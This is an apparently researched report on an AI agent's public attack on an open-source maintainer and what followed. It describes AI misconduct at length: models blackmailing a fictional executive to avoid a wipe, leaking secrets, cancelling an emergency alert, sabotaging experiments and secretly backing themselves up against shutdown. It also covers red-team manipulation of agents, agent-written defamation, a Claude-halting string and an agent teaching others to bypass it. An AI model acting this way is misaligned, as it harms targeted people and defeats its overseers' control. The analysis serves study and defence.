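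Most of the leading models threatened Johnson. Claude told him that the board and others would receive details of the affair if he went ahead, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These widely reported figures cover only five of the 16 models tested, each from a different company.

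The researchers also varied the scenario to find out what caused the blackmail.

| Version of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| A model with different goals will replace this one | The five models above blackmailed Johnson in 79% to 96% of runs |
| A better model with the same goals will replace this one | Models still resorted to blackmail |
| No replacement and no conflict over goals | No model resorted to blackmail |
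| Instructions forbid using personal affairs as leverage | Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% |
| The model first considers whether the situation is a test | Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test |

Blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, so these models did not simply blackmail people whenever they found a secret. Salib takes the last result as evidence that models may behave worse in real use than in tests. That may be true, but the model itself sorted the runs into real and test scenarios, and whatever led it towards blackmail in a particular run could also have led it to treat the scenario as real.

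In a second scenario, a model could leak its employer's secrets to a competitor that shared its goal. All 16 models did so, at rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. Nobody had threatened the models with a shutdown in this scenario, although Shambaugh wrote that they leaked information to avoid one. The scenario is therefore closer to his own case than the blackmail test was, because MJ Rathbun was pursuing a goal and faced no threat to itself.

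The lethal actions came from a third scenario, in which Johnson was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

Lynch and the other researchers acknowledged that the blackmail test was also artificial. Nolan quotes them as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They expected that real situations would usually give a model better alternatives, and they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

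Lynch played down the immediate risk because, he told VentureBeat, the AI systems of the day were "largely gated through permission barriers" that kept them from doing this kind of harm. If so, an agent without those barriers could cause harm in much less contrived circumstances. OpenClaw gave many people such an agent seven months later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) pointed to OpenClaw's broad permissions and called the MJ Rathbun incident "a real-world warning sign".

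### How the test compares with the attack

| Feature | The blackmail test | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Often a set aim, such as promoting American industry | Fixing scientific software and blogging about it |
| Threat to the agent | Deletion the same day | None. It had lost one pull request |
| Leverage | Evidence of a secret affair | A public record on GitHub, with nothing embarrassing in it |
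| Action | A private threat with a condition attached | A public accusation with no condition |
| Other options | Few, and colleagues' failed attempts made persuasion look hopeless | Asking for an explanation, appealing to other maintainers or choosing another task |
| Instructions | No order to do harm, and in some versions an order not to | No published order to attack, but a combative SOUL.md |
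| Target | Fictional | Real |

A threat differs from a public accusation in practice as well as in law. A blackmailer has power only while the secret is kept, and the victim can prevent the harm by giving in. Shambaugh couldn't do that, because he learned of the accusations after the agent had published them, and merging the code wouldn't have removed the post. The post could still have shamed him into changing his mind or turned other people against him, but the agent had already used most of its leverage by publishing it.

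A less famous result from the study is a closer match to the MJ Rathbun incident. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife about the affair without threatening him. It posed as an automated security system and falsely claimed that company policy required the disclosure. Like MJ Rathbun, it harmed the person in its way by telling others about him and offered him no bargain. However, the affair was real, whereas MJ Rathbun published false claims, and did so under its own name.

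If MJ Rathbun acted on its own, which is likely but unproven, its conduct is in one respect more worrying than the test results. Lynch and the other researchers expected that real situations would offer ways out and that models would take them. MJ Rathbun had several and still published the attack, even though the worst outcome it faced was that a few lines of code would go unused.

The operator's instructions make the comparison less alarming. Salib notes that the researchers in this study, unlike those in some earlier experiments, did not tell the models to pursue their goals at all costs. MJ Rathbun was under less pressure than those models, but it had more encouragement to fight because its instructions were to "call things out" and not to "stand down".

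We also can't tell from the incident how often agents behave like this. The researchers knew how many times they had run each test, but nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents have had a contribution refused. One attack among 10,000 such agents would be a rate of 0.01%, while one among 20 would be 5%. Shambaugh had good grounds for saying that such an attack was possible, but not that it was likely to happen to others.

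### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The company traced the earlier failures mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and included no examples of a model using tools. As a result, Claude was less likely to behave well as an agent.

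This may help explain why the OpenClaw agent, in Shambaugh's words, "had no such compunctions" about writing an attack that he expected chatbots to refuse. A model that learned to behave well as a chatbot can apply that training poorly when it reads in a file that it is a programmer with a GitHub account. Nobody can check whether the model's training had this gap without knowing which model wrote the attack.

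When Anthropic trained a model on examples of refusing to misbehave in situations much like the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the same examples so that the model also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to 3%. Anthropic then got an equally good result with about a twenty-eighth as much data, using material unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

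The last method is the most relevant to MJ Rathbun, because a quarrel over a pull request differs greatly from a plan to replace an office assistant. After training on artificial scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A good score on the 2025 test is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do after a maintainer rejected its code.

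The good scores may also overstate how safe the models are. Haiku 4.5 was the first Claude model with a perfect score, but it often remarked that the blackmail scenario looked like a test. Willison quotes the system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model and explains that it did not trust the results to represent what Haiku would do in a real situation. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers later suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, which is still far below 96%.

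In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in models from six companies. In one simulation, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took a covert step in one run, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, though many openly interfered without permission. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures, because they adjusted the scenario until it produced failures in particular models.

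They also wrote a scenario inspired by MJ Rathbun. An operator tells an OpenClaw agent to close its pull requests, write a last blog post and prepare for shutdown. Gemini, acting as the agent, was instructed to comply gracefully, but it wrote, "First, I need to back myself up." It copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove them, it took down the visible request and secretly saved another copy.

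This striking result has little to do with what happened to Shambaugh. The scenario tests how an agent reacts to its own shutdown, not to a maintainer refusing its code. When MJ Rathbun's operator shut it down, no one reported that it resisted.

Lynch and colleagues distinguish "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it pursues its own aims against its user's instructions. If the operator ordered the attack, it was harmful compliance. If not, "agentic misalignment" still fits imperfectly, because the operator had told the agent to respond as it liked and had prohibited very little. The agent may have taken vague instructions too far, without any conflict with its user. The researchers treat two disputed points as settled when they describe the agent as autonomous and its aim as coercion.

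### OpenClaw agents under stress

While MJ Rathbun was active on GitHub, a team led from Northeastern University was testing other OpenClaw agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The team ran six agents, four on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and unrestricted use of shell commands, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

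The researchers found at least ten serious security failures, many of which began when an agent obeyed somebody who was not its owner. In one case, Natalie Shapira asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a message. After she twice approved resetting its whole email account, it did so and lost access to its mail.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord group and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added "holidays" with their own rules. On one of these, Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it agreed. Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

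The case closest to Shambaugh's involved defamation. Shapira pretended to be Ash's owner and told it that "Haman Harasha", a name taken from the villain of the Book of Esther, was planning violence. She told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended. Within minutes, study participants were asking Shapira about the message.

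Ash didn't try to check the accusation, so the case supports Shambaugh's point that a person could easily use an agent to smear somebody. It doesn't support the more alarming possibility he raised, that an agent might start a smear campaign by itself, because Ash was following detailed orders.

The agents generally showed much less initiative than the team expected. They rarely set up scheduled tasks unless their owners told them to, and they kept asking for instructions even after being told to work independently. Even a simple order to answer email took days of correction, because an agent kept replying to messages it had already answered. Shapira and colleagues placed the agents at level 2 on a 0-to-5 autonomy scale. At that level, an agent can complete a defined task but can't reliably recognize when to hand over to a person.

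This somewhat supports those who doubt that MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without an order. But its operator had told it to create reminders for almost everything and to stop asking for help, which would have overcome much of the passivity that the team observed. MJ Rathbun's behavior also fits an inability to recognize when to hand over to a human. A more capable agent might have realized that it should let its operator decide whether to publicly accuse a named person.

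The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, no matter how Shapira presented the request. Another refused more than 14 variations on a set of hidden or disguised commands. The team set out to find weaknesses and did not measure how often they occurred. It also ignored OpenClaw's security advice by letting strangers talk to the agents directly. MJ Rathbun's operator had done something similar, since anybody on GitHub could write a comment that the agent would read.

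### Does the autonomy disappear on inspection?

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project thinks that researchers in studies like these find what they are looking for. He argues that safety researchers need evidence of danger the way doctoral students need a statistically significant result, and that finding AI to be only large-scale computing would not make the front page. He compares the autonomy that vanishes on disclosure to a spirit that fails to appear at a séance when the lights come on.

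Mueller is right that researchers design many of these tests to produce failures, as Lynch and colleagues openly say they did. But they and the Northeastern team also published less alarming results, including that some models never sabotaged anything and some agents barely acted without orders. That contradicts Mueller's claim that nobody in the field tries to measure the limits of AI autonomy.

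Anthropic's published methods show that the researchers supplied the secret, the threat and the deadline, but that does not invalidate the blackmail result either. Mueller often finds conflicting objectives behind such results, yet some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement had the same goals. Although the researchers made blackmail tempting, the models still chose it. Mueller is right if autonomy requires a situation that nobody arranged, but the models did act autonomously in the narrower sense of taking a harmful step that nobody requested.

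Mueller also listed questions that journalists should have asked about MJ Rathbun. The operator's statement and the public record now answer most of them.

| Mueller's question | What came out |
|---|---|
| Which model was it? | Unknown. The operator used several and did not say which wrote the attack. |
| Was the software community real or simulated? | Real. |
| Did the agent open its own account? | Unknown. The Northeastern agents needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. |
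| Did a person tell it to submit code? | Yes, in general terms. The operator did not mention choosing Matplotlib. |
| Did anyone plan to test its reaction to a rejection? | The operator called the project a social experiment but described no such plan. |
| Who set up the blog, and could anyone read it? | The agent built it on the operator's instructions, and it was public. |
| Did a person set rules for the posts? | The operator told it to blog often about its dealings on GitHub, but denied dictating this post. |
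| Did a person tell it to react angrily? | No published instruction does, but SOUL.md told it not to "stand down". |
| Was Shambaugh part of the experiment, or connected to Anthropic? | Nothing published suggests either. |
| Did Shambaugh know that an AI had submitted the code? | Yes. The agent's website described it as an OpenClaw agent. |

These answers partly support Mueller. Much of what looked spontaneous in the first news reports had a human source, including the coding, the blogging and at least some of the combative tone. But the disclosed instructions don't contain the most important decision, which was to investigate Shambaugh and publish accusations against him. The operator chose what to disclose, though, so Mueller could fairly reply that the disclosure is incomplete.

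Even if Mueller is right about the instructions, the danger is not much smaller, because careless instructions are easy to write and the operator's were mostly ordinary. He also complains that evidence of autonomy often consists of misbehaviour in 3%, 10% or 20% of tests. Even a 3% rate would mean 30 attacks for every thousand refusals.

### Later incidents and the word "rogue"

Agents caused several incidents later in 2026 that were more serious than this one. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found a way to cheat on the test, as Glyn Moody recounts in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). The same month, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In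 October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to a police website.

The incidents support Shambaugh's broader warning that agents would act against real people and organizations without being ordered to, though none involved blackmail or revenge on a critic. The AISI case is the closest to his, because that agent was also trying to get code past a maintainer. It is also better evidence than his case, because AISI could examine its agent's records, while MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the server.

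Moody objects to calling any of these agents "rogue", a word he thinks makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. Researchers discussed the same objection in a conversation published by AIhub (2026). Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the companies to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, after it bites a child, protests that the dog is wild. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State University said a "rogue" agent had not made its decision by itself, because a company had designed it badly and failed to test it.

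Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University was more willing to use the word "rogue". He thought AI systems could create programs that spread and persist beyond anyone's control, as some old computer viruses do, and that the word reasonably described this. He also blamed OpenAI for poor monitoring, and said people in safety-critical work have known for decades that they can't leave any automated system entirely alone.

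Slavkovik's comparison suits MJ Rathbun well, with the operator holding the leash. Hosseini's criticism is harder to apply, because the agent combined Steinberger's free software, some company's model and the operator's instructions, and no single company had designed or tested the combination. "Rogue" fits badly even in Dietterich's sense. MJ Rathbun used the accounts and permissions it had for its ordinary work and did not escape from anything, and its operator could have switched it off at any time.

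## What risk do such attacks pose to maintainers, and what defences exist?

An attack like the February 11 post takes up hours of a maintainer's time and may damage their reputation. The larger danger, which did not occur at Matplotlib, is that a maintainer gives in and lets bad code into software that millions of people use. Open-source projects and GitHub have since added many controls, but nearly all of them limit what comes into a project, not what an agent publishes about its maintainers.

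### One volunteer, many users

Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that, in security jargon, he was the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or decide, and the term usually refers to government campaigns that use many accounts. One blog post signed by the agent is a very small example, and nobody has proved that the agent acted autonomously. "Gatekeeper" is the part of the phrase that fits best, because companies that install Matplotlib rely on the judgment of maintainers whose names they don't know. An attacker who persuaded one volunteer to accept a change might reach a million computers that they couldn't break into directly.

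People had already done this without AI. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a free set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on, as an unpaid hobby. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened to Collin in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless patches. The following April, a "Jigar Kumar" started complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was not being merged, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. A "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested handing the project over. About ten weeks after Kumar's first complaint, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

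Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022, and hid a backdoor in test files in February 2024. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it 33 days after the first infected release, when it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux.

Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. The timeline lists only seven messages from them. Jia Tan's two years of useful work took most of the effort in the operation, and agents are making such work easier too. In July 2026, the agent that AISI was testing tried a similar method, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code.

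MJ Rathbun's attack was much cruder than the one on xz Utils. Kumar and Ens posed as disappointed users and seemed to offer a tired man relief, while MJ Rathbun insulted Shambaugh and offered him nothing. Matplotlib was also a harder target, because even if Shambaugh had given in, the agent would still have needed a second core developer's approval. Most open-source projects have only one maintainer, so they are more like xz Utils than Matplotlib.

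### What an attacker has to get right

To get code merged by attacking a maintainer's reputation, an agent has to find material about the maintainer, write something damaging, publish it where people will see it, and make the maintainer give in. MJ Rathbun completed the early steps easily, but the maintainer did not give in.

The agent could find material with a few commands, because a maintainer's work leaves years of public decisions and arguments on GitHub. Private life is also getting easier to search. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, generative AI can go through a target's posts, photos and comments and compile a dossier in minutes, a task that might once have taken a person days or weeks. Shambaugh had left little of his private life for the agent to find. On The Shamblog, he worried more about people who reuse a username across public social media accounts and don't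 realise that AI can connect the accounts.

In *Generative AI as a Vector for Harassment and Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2023), the criminologist Sameer Hinduja described the next steps, writing and publishing an attack. He explained that harassment used to be limited by the time, creativity and effort it took to carry out each attack by hand. "That is no longer a limitation," he wrote, because the whole process can be automated.

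The Matplotlib case partly supports this. Software wrote and published the attack, but it did so only once. Hinduja was also writing about aggressors who use AI to save themselves work, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator apparently had no wish to harass anybody. This suggests that the effort of writing an attack had also been deterring attacks over minor grievances. Few people are angry enough about a small rejected patch to spend an evening researching and writing 1,100 words about the person who closed it, but an agent can do so without anyone being angry.

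Within a day, the post was on the first page of Google results for Shambaugh's name. He expected a person who found it to be confused and then, with luck, to ask him about it or click through to GitHub. He was less confident about a chatbot screening job applications. That fear is reasonable, but nobody has reported a chatbot repeating the agent's accusations about him as fact. His case is now a poor test of it, because a search for his name turns up many articles that take his side. If no newspaper has written about a maintainer, an attack could be the most detailed page about them on the internet.

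If the agent was trying to make Shambaugh yield, it failed. Matplotlib did not merge the code, decided the change wasn't worth making, and later tightened its rules on agents. Shambaugh told Weiss that people in public-facing roles develop "a bit of a thick skin" and that the post hadn't bothered him personally. He was more excited about volunteering than before.

Other maintainers who have seen what happened to Shambaugh might yield to such pressure less visibly, by leaving a dubious pull request open, closing it without giving a reason, or no longer volunteering. Nobody has surveyed maintainers to find out whether this is happening.

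An attacker with many agents could succeed even if few targets gave in. Shambaugh estimated that one person with a hundred agents could affect thousands of people. He told Weiss that the attack on him took one or two hours of the agent's time. At two hours each, a hundred agents could produce 1,200 such posts a day, and if one target in 200 gave in, an invented rate, that would be six a day. A real campaign on this scale would face suspended accounts and models that refused to help, and hundreds of similar posts would soon expose it. But Shambaugh is right that courts and other institutions are used to a bad actor with "a single-digit number of targets".

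### Why the answer costs more than the attack

The agent could accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy in one sentence. To check the accusation, a reader has to find the original issue, notice that Shambaugh wrote it, read the comments reserving it for newcomers, and compare it with his merged work. Few people will do that for a stranger. Shambaugh spent hours on his first reply and was still giving interviews a month later.

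AI can also help with a rebuttal by collecting links or drafting a reply, but producing the text is the easy part. The reply has to reach the people who saw the attack and persuade them to keep reading. It also has to be accurate, because the attacker's supporters could use any mistake to discredit it, while the attacker has less need to be careful.

Shambaugh could point to a public GitHub thread in his defence, but someone falsely accused of an affair or a bribe has no such record to disprove it. On The Shamblog, he concluded that "living a life above reproach will not defend you" after imagining such an accusation reaching the victim's family with an incriminating AI-generated picture.

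The Matplotlib maintainer called himself a "uniquely well-prepared first target" in The Shamblog's third post. He already knew the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had frozen his credit reports, which makes it harder for someone to borrow money in his name. He also understood how OpenClaw agents worked and had the time and skill to write a clear reply. He told Weiss that he "totally got lucky", because this agent identified itself and did not write like a person.

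"The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. The number is rhetorical, but many volunteers do lack these advantages. He pointed out that attacks this intense used to be aimed mostly at public figures, who are more likely to have help answering them. His reply seems to have limited the damage. He wrote that it had worked "for now", and there is no public evidence that he has lost a job or position because of the post.

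### Tom, and a short list of later cases

The closest later case began on Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the TomWikiAssist account was writing about AI safety and forecasting until volunteer editors recognised the style as a machine's. The agent, known as Tom, admitted that it ran on Claude through OpenClaw. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, and Tom stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account.

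Tom belonged to Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company. He had deployed it because there was "a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the I'm being censored playbook after getting banned*.

Days after the block, the editor responsible asked Tom what its purpose had been. Tom replied at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it didn't work. Tom accused that editor of harassment and of calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots. Wikipedia then stopped Tom from editing even its own discussion page, so it turned to a blog on GitHub. "I got interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices," it complained, as quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

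According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the AI agent Tom published its complaint only after waiting 48 hours to calm down, as its own rule required. The delay did not make the complaint much fairer. Tom conceded that the block was "fair" but portrayed the editors as hostile and, as The Wikipedian noticed, left out the complaint it had filed against one of them. On Moltbook, Tom also told other agents how to get around the string.

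Tom made almost the same complaint as MJ Rathbun, that volunteers had asked who it was instead of judging its work. But none of these accounts reports that Tom searched an editor's past or invented an editor's motives, so this was a milder attack. The episode is also weak evidence that agents make such attacks unprompted. Jacobs said he might have suggested that Tom write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. The accused editor also found GitHub records showing that the operator had changed Tom's code between the two uses of the string.

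English Wikipedia adopted its general ban on AI-written text on March 20, 2026, after it blocked Tom. Tom had broken older rules, which required approval for bots and prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Malwarebytes wrongly dates the general ban to March 2025, which would mean that Tom broke it too.

On March 19, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make a program's traffic look as if it comes from an ordinary home. It stopped when editors caught it.

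Few other cases are documented. On November 14, 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Matias (2026) expected both accidental and deliberate harassment to become more common, but the example in the post was Shambaugh's case, from nine months earlier. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may be keeping quiet about them, especially if the agent wrote privately to an employer or passed as a human.

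### Rules against unsupervised agents

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies for contributors in 245 of them, about one in eight. It added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and understanding the code.

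Bans on fully autonomous agents are less common, making up 13.8% (about 26) of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted. Bitcoin, the code editor Zed and the Python library Requests all have one. Several projects mention OpenClaw by name, including Requests and the command-line tool Starship. Of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, maintainers created 84 in 2026. The attack on Shambaugh may have prompted some of them, but OpenClaw was spreading at the same time, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

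The maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python software, require a human who understands the AI's work "due to the foundational nature of our projects" (quoted in Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). This reason is close to Shambaugh's gatekeeper argument. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly tell the agent to stop and to update its memory so that it leaves the project alone in future. This may work on an agent that reads the instructions first, but MJ Rathbun had missed the discussion that reserved the issue it worked on for people.

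Maintainers of Vitest, a tool for testing web software, have a better method. They label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. They don't have to prove that an agent wrote it, and an honest newcomer only has to reply to keep it open.

Other rules are harder on newcomers. Maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, close pull requests from new contributors if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. Among all 281 policies, 27.8% prohibit using AI to communicate with the project and 13.9% explicitly permit it. Such bans disadvantage people who struggle to write in English. Some maintainers have revised their rules to keep AI away from easy issues that come with instructions, much as Matplotlib does, which helps beginners who want to learn.

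Neither study measured whether the rules reduced the number of bad contributions. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear how banning users or restricting new contributors affects a project in the long run. A rule can't prevent an attack like MJ Rathbun's, which came after a maintainer enforced one, but it can make the accusation less personal. If a maintainer closes a pull request and links to a specific written ban, readers can check that the maintainer is applying the project's decision.

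### Limiting and vouching for contributors

Some projects limit what contributors can submit instead of restricting AI tools. Kilo Code, an AI coding assistant, generally allows each contributor three open pull requests. The maintainers of Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, want to approve significant changes before anyone submits them. PocketBase, a small database program, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders because of AI spam. A newcomer can still describe a fix and link to a copy of the code, but a maintainer may not look at it.

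In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, introduced Vouch, a tool that prevents people from contributing to a project until someone the project trusts has vouched for them. He argued that projects could once trust strangers by default because contributing took effort, and that AI had removed that effort. Trusted people can also block a bad contributor by "denouncing" them. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists, so that someone trusted by one project can be recognised by another.

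Vouch would probably have kept out MJ Rathbun, whose account was new. Jia Tan would still have got in, because Collin would gladly have vouched for someone who had spent two years earning his trust.

Vouch makes it harder for honest beginners to contribute, because they need to know somebody, or at least introduce themselves and wait. A mistaken denunciation could be worse. Ghostty's policy warns that its list of people who submit AI slop is public and that other projects may use it. Someone wrongly listed therefore faces a small version of Shambaugh's problem, a damaging public claim that spreads further than the correction. No published figures show how often this happens or how much slop Vouch has prevented.

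Hashimoto has since decided to move Ghostty's development off GitHub because the site was getting in the way of work, but plans to keep a read-only copy there. Vouch isn't tied to GitHub, so a project can take its list along when it moves.

### GitHub's new controls

On February 13, two days after the attack, GitHub gave maintainers the option to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). GitHub presented the settings as part of a wider effort to help maintainers, and developers had been asking for them for years, so they may not have been a response to Shambaugh's story, despite the timing.

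GitHub added more controls in the summer. *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project, and a list of trusted people exempt from it. *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) extended the collaborators-only restriction to issues. *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) lets an organisation manage the cap for all its projects in one place.

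| Control | Available from | Would it have stopped MJ Rathbun's pull request? | Effect on an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull requests | February 13 | Yes | Cannot propose code on GitHub |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | February 13 | Yes | Needs a maintainer's trust first |
| Cap on open pull requests | June 17 | No. The agent opened only one at Matplotlib | Small, since most beginners start with one |
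| Issues from collaborators only | June 29 | No | Cannot report a bug through GitHub |
| Cap managed across an organisation | August 6 | No | The same as for the ordinary cap |

The options that would have stopped the agent would also have stopped every beginner Shambaugh wrote the issue for. One developer called the February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests and let projects block those instead, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). Others replied that maintainers have always been free to refuse outside help. Blocking only agents' pull requests is sensible in principle, but GitHub would need a reliable way to recognise an agent that uses an ordinary account.

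The cap on pull requests is a fairer compromise. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says it has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says it keeps submissions at a level the project can handle. Even Vincent Koc of OpenClaw, who had to build bots to fight spam, welcomed it. These reports from busy projects are useful, but GitHub chose them and gives no before-and-after figures. It does report that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month across the site, up from about 25 million in January 2023, but that figure doesn't measure how much unwanted work volunteers receive, because it counts only accepted pull requests.

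A cap in each project also does little to limit an agent that spreads its work across projects. MJ Rathbun had been to five others before it reached Matplotlib. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across projects. It also plans to exempt contributors automatically based on signals such as an account's age or an earlier merged pull request. Those signals would have counted against MJ Rathbun, but they would also count against a student new to GitHub.

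None of these settings affects GitHub's web-hosting service, where the agent published its attack. Maintainers can hide comments, however, and since April they have been able to mark a hidden comment as "Low Quality", according to Maintainer Month (2026). They could hide the agent's link on the pull request, but the post itself would stay online.

### What a person under attack can do

Nobody has tested a standard response to an attack by an agent, so the best guide is what Shambaugh did. Some of those steps have to be taken before an attack, such as removing personal details from data brokers and using different usernames on different sites, so that an agent has less information to use. This disadvantages newcomers, because systems for judging whom to trust favour a long public history under one name, and a beginner who hides their past well may look very much like a new bot.

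Victims should save a copy of the attack and the discussion around it before anyone edits or deletes them. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account. Evidence can disappear quickly, as when the operator later decided to erase the server. It also helps to work out early whether the author is an agent, because if there is a real chance that it's an angry person, physical safety comes before reputation.

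Shambaugh published a factual account under his own name the day after the attack, with links so readers could check it. This gave reporters and search engines a source other than the attack. It worked in this case, but it may not work for a lesser-known person, whose reply may only draw attention to a post that nobody had read. If the attack has few readers, it may be better to prepare an account and share it only if someone asks. A colleague can also reply on behalf of the project, so the maintainer doesn't have to defend the decision alone. Legal remedies are slower and depend on finding the agent's operator.

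One countermeasure is to post the string that makes Claude stop responding, as people did all over MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages. It works only on agents that use Claude, and Tom's case shows that an operator can get around it. It can also hurt the person it is meant to help, since it may be why Claude broke off when Shambaugh asked about the incident. An employer who asked Claude the same question could also get no answer, and would then have to rely on the top search results.

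## Who is answerable when an agent defames someone?

The operator is the person most clearly answerable for the February 11 post, but Shambaugh would probably struggle to win a defamation case against them. He doesn't know the operator's name, and most of the post's insults are opinion, which US law protects. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a lawsuit over the post.

### Who controlled what

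Nobody can sue MJ Rathbun, because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. A claim would have to be against one of the people or companies the agent depended on.

| Candidate | What they controlled | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The agent's instructions, accounts, choice of models and off switch | Anonymous, and denies ordering or reading the post |
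| The model's maker | The training and safety filters of the model that wrote the post | Unidentified, and had no warning about this agent |
| OpenClaw's developers | The software's design and default settings | Did not run this agent or see what it did |
| GitHub | The account and the website that carried the post | Federal law protects hosts |

In his first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that, in theory, "whoever deployed any given agent is responsible for its actions". GitHub takes the same position about its own site in its *Terms of Service*. Only a human may create an account, but that person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, and the account's owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". The current terms date from April 27, 2026, but GitHub has had a rule like this for years.

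GitHub's terms are a contract with its users, so Shambaugh probably couldn't sue the operator for breaking them. He could use them as evidence that whoever opened the account had agreed to answer for it. But GitHub requires only a valid email address to open a free account, so the operator could accept full responsibility without giving a real name.

### The elements of defamation

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the details vary by state. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court listed five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the plaintiff, have a defamatory meaning the third party would understand, and cause injury.

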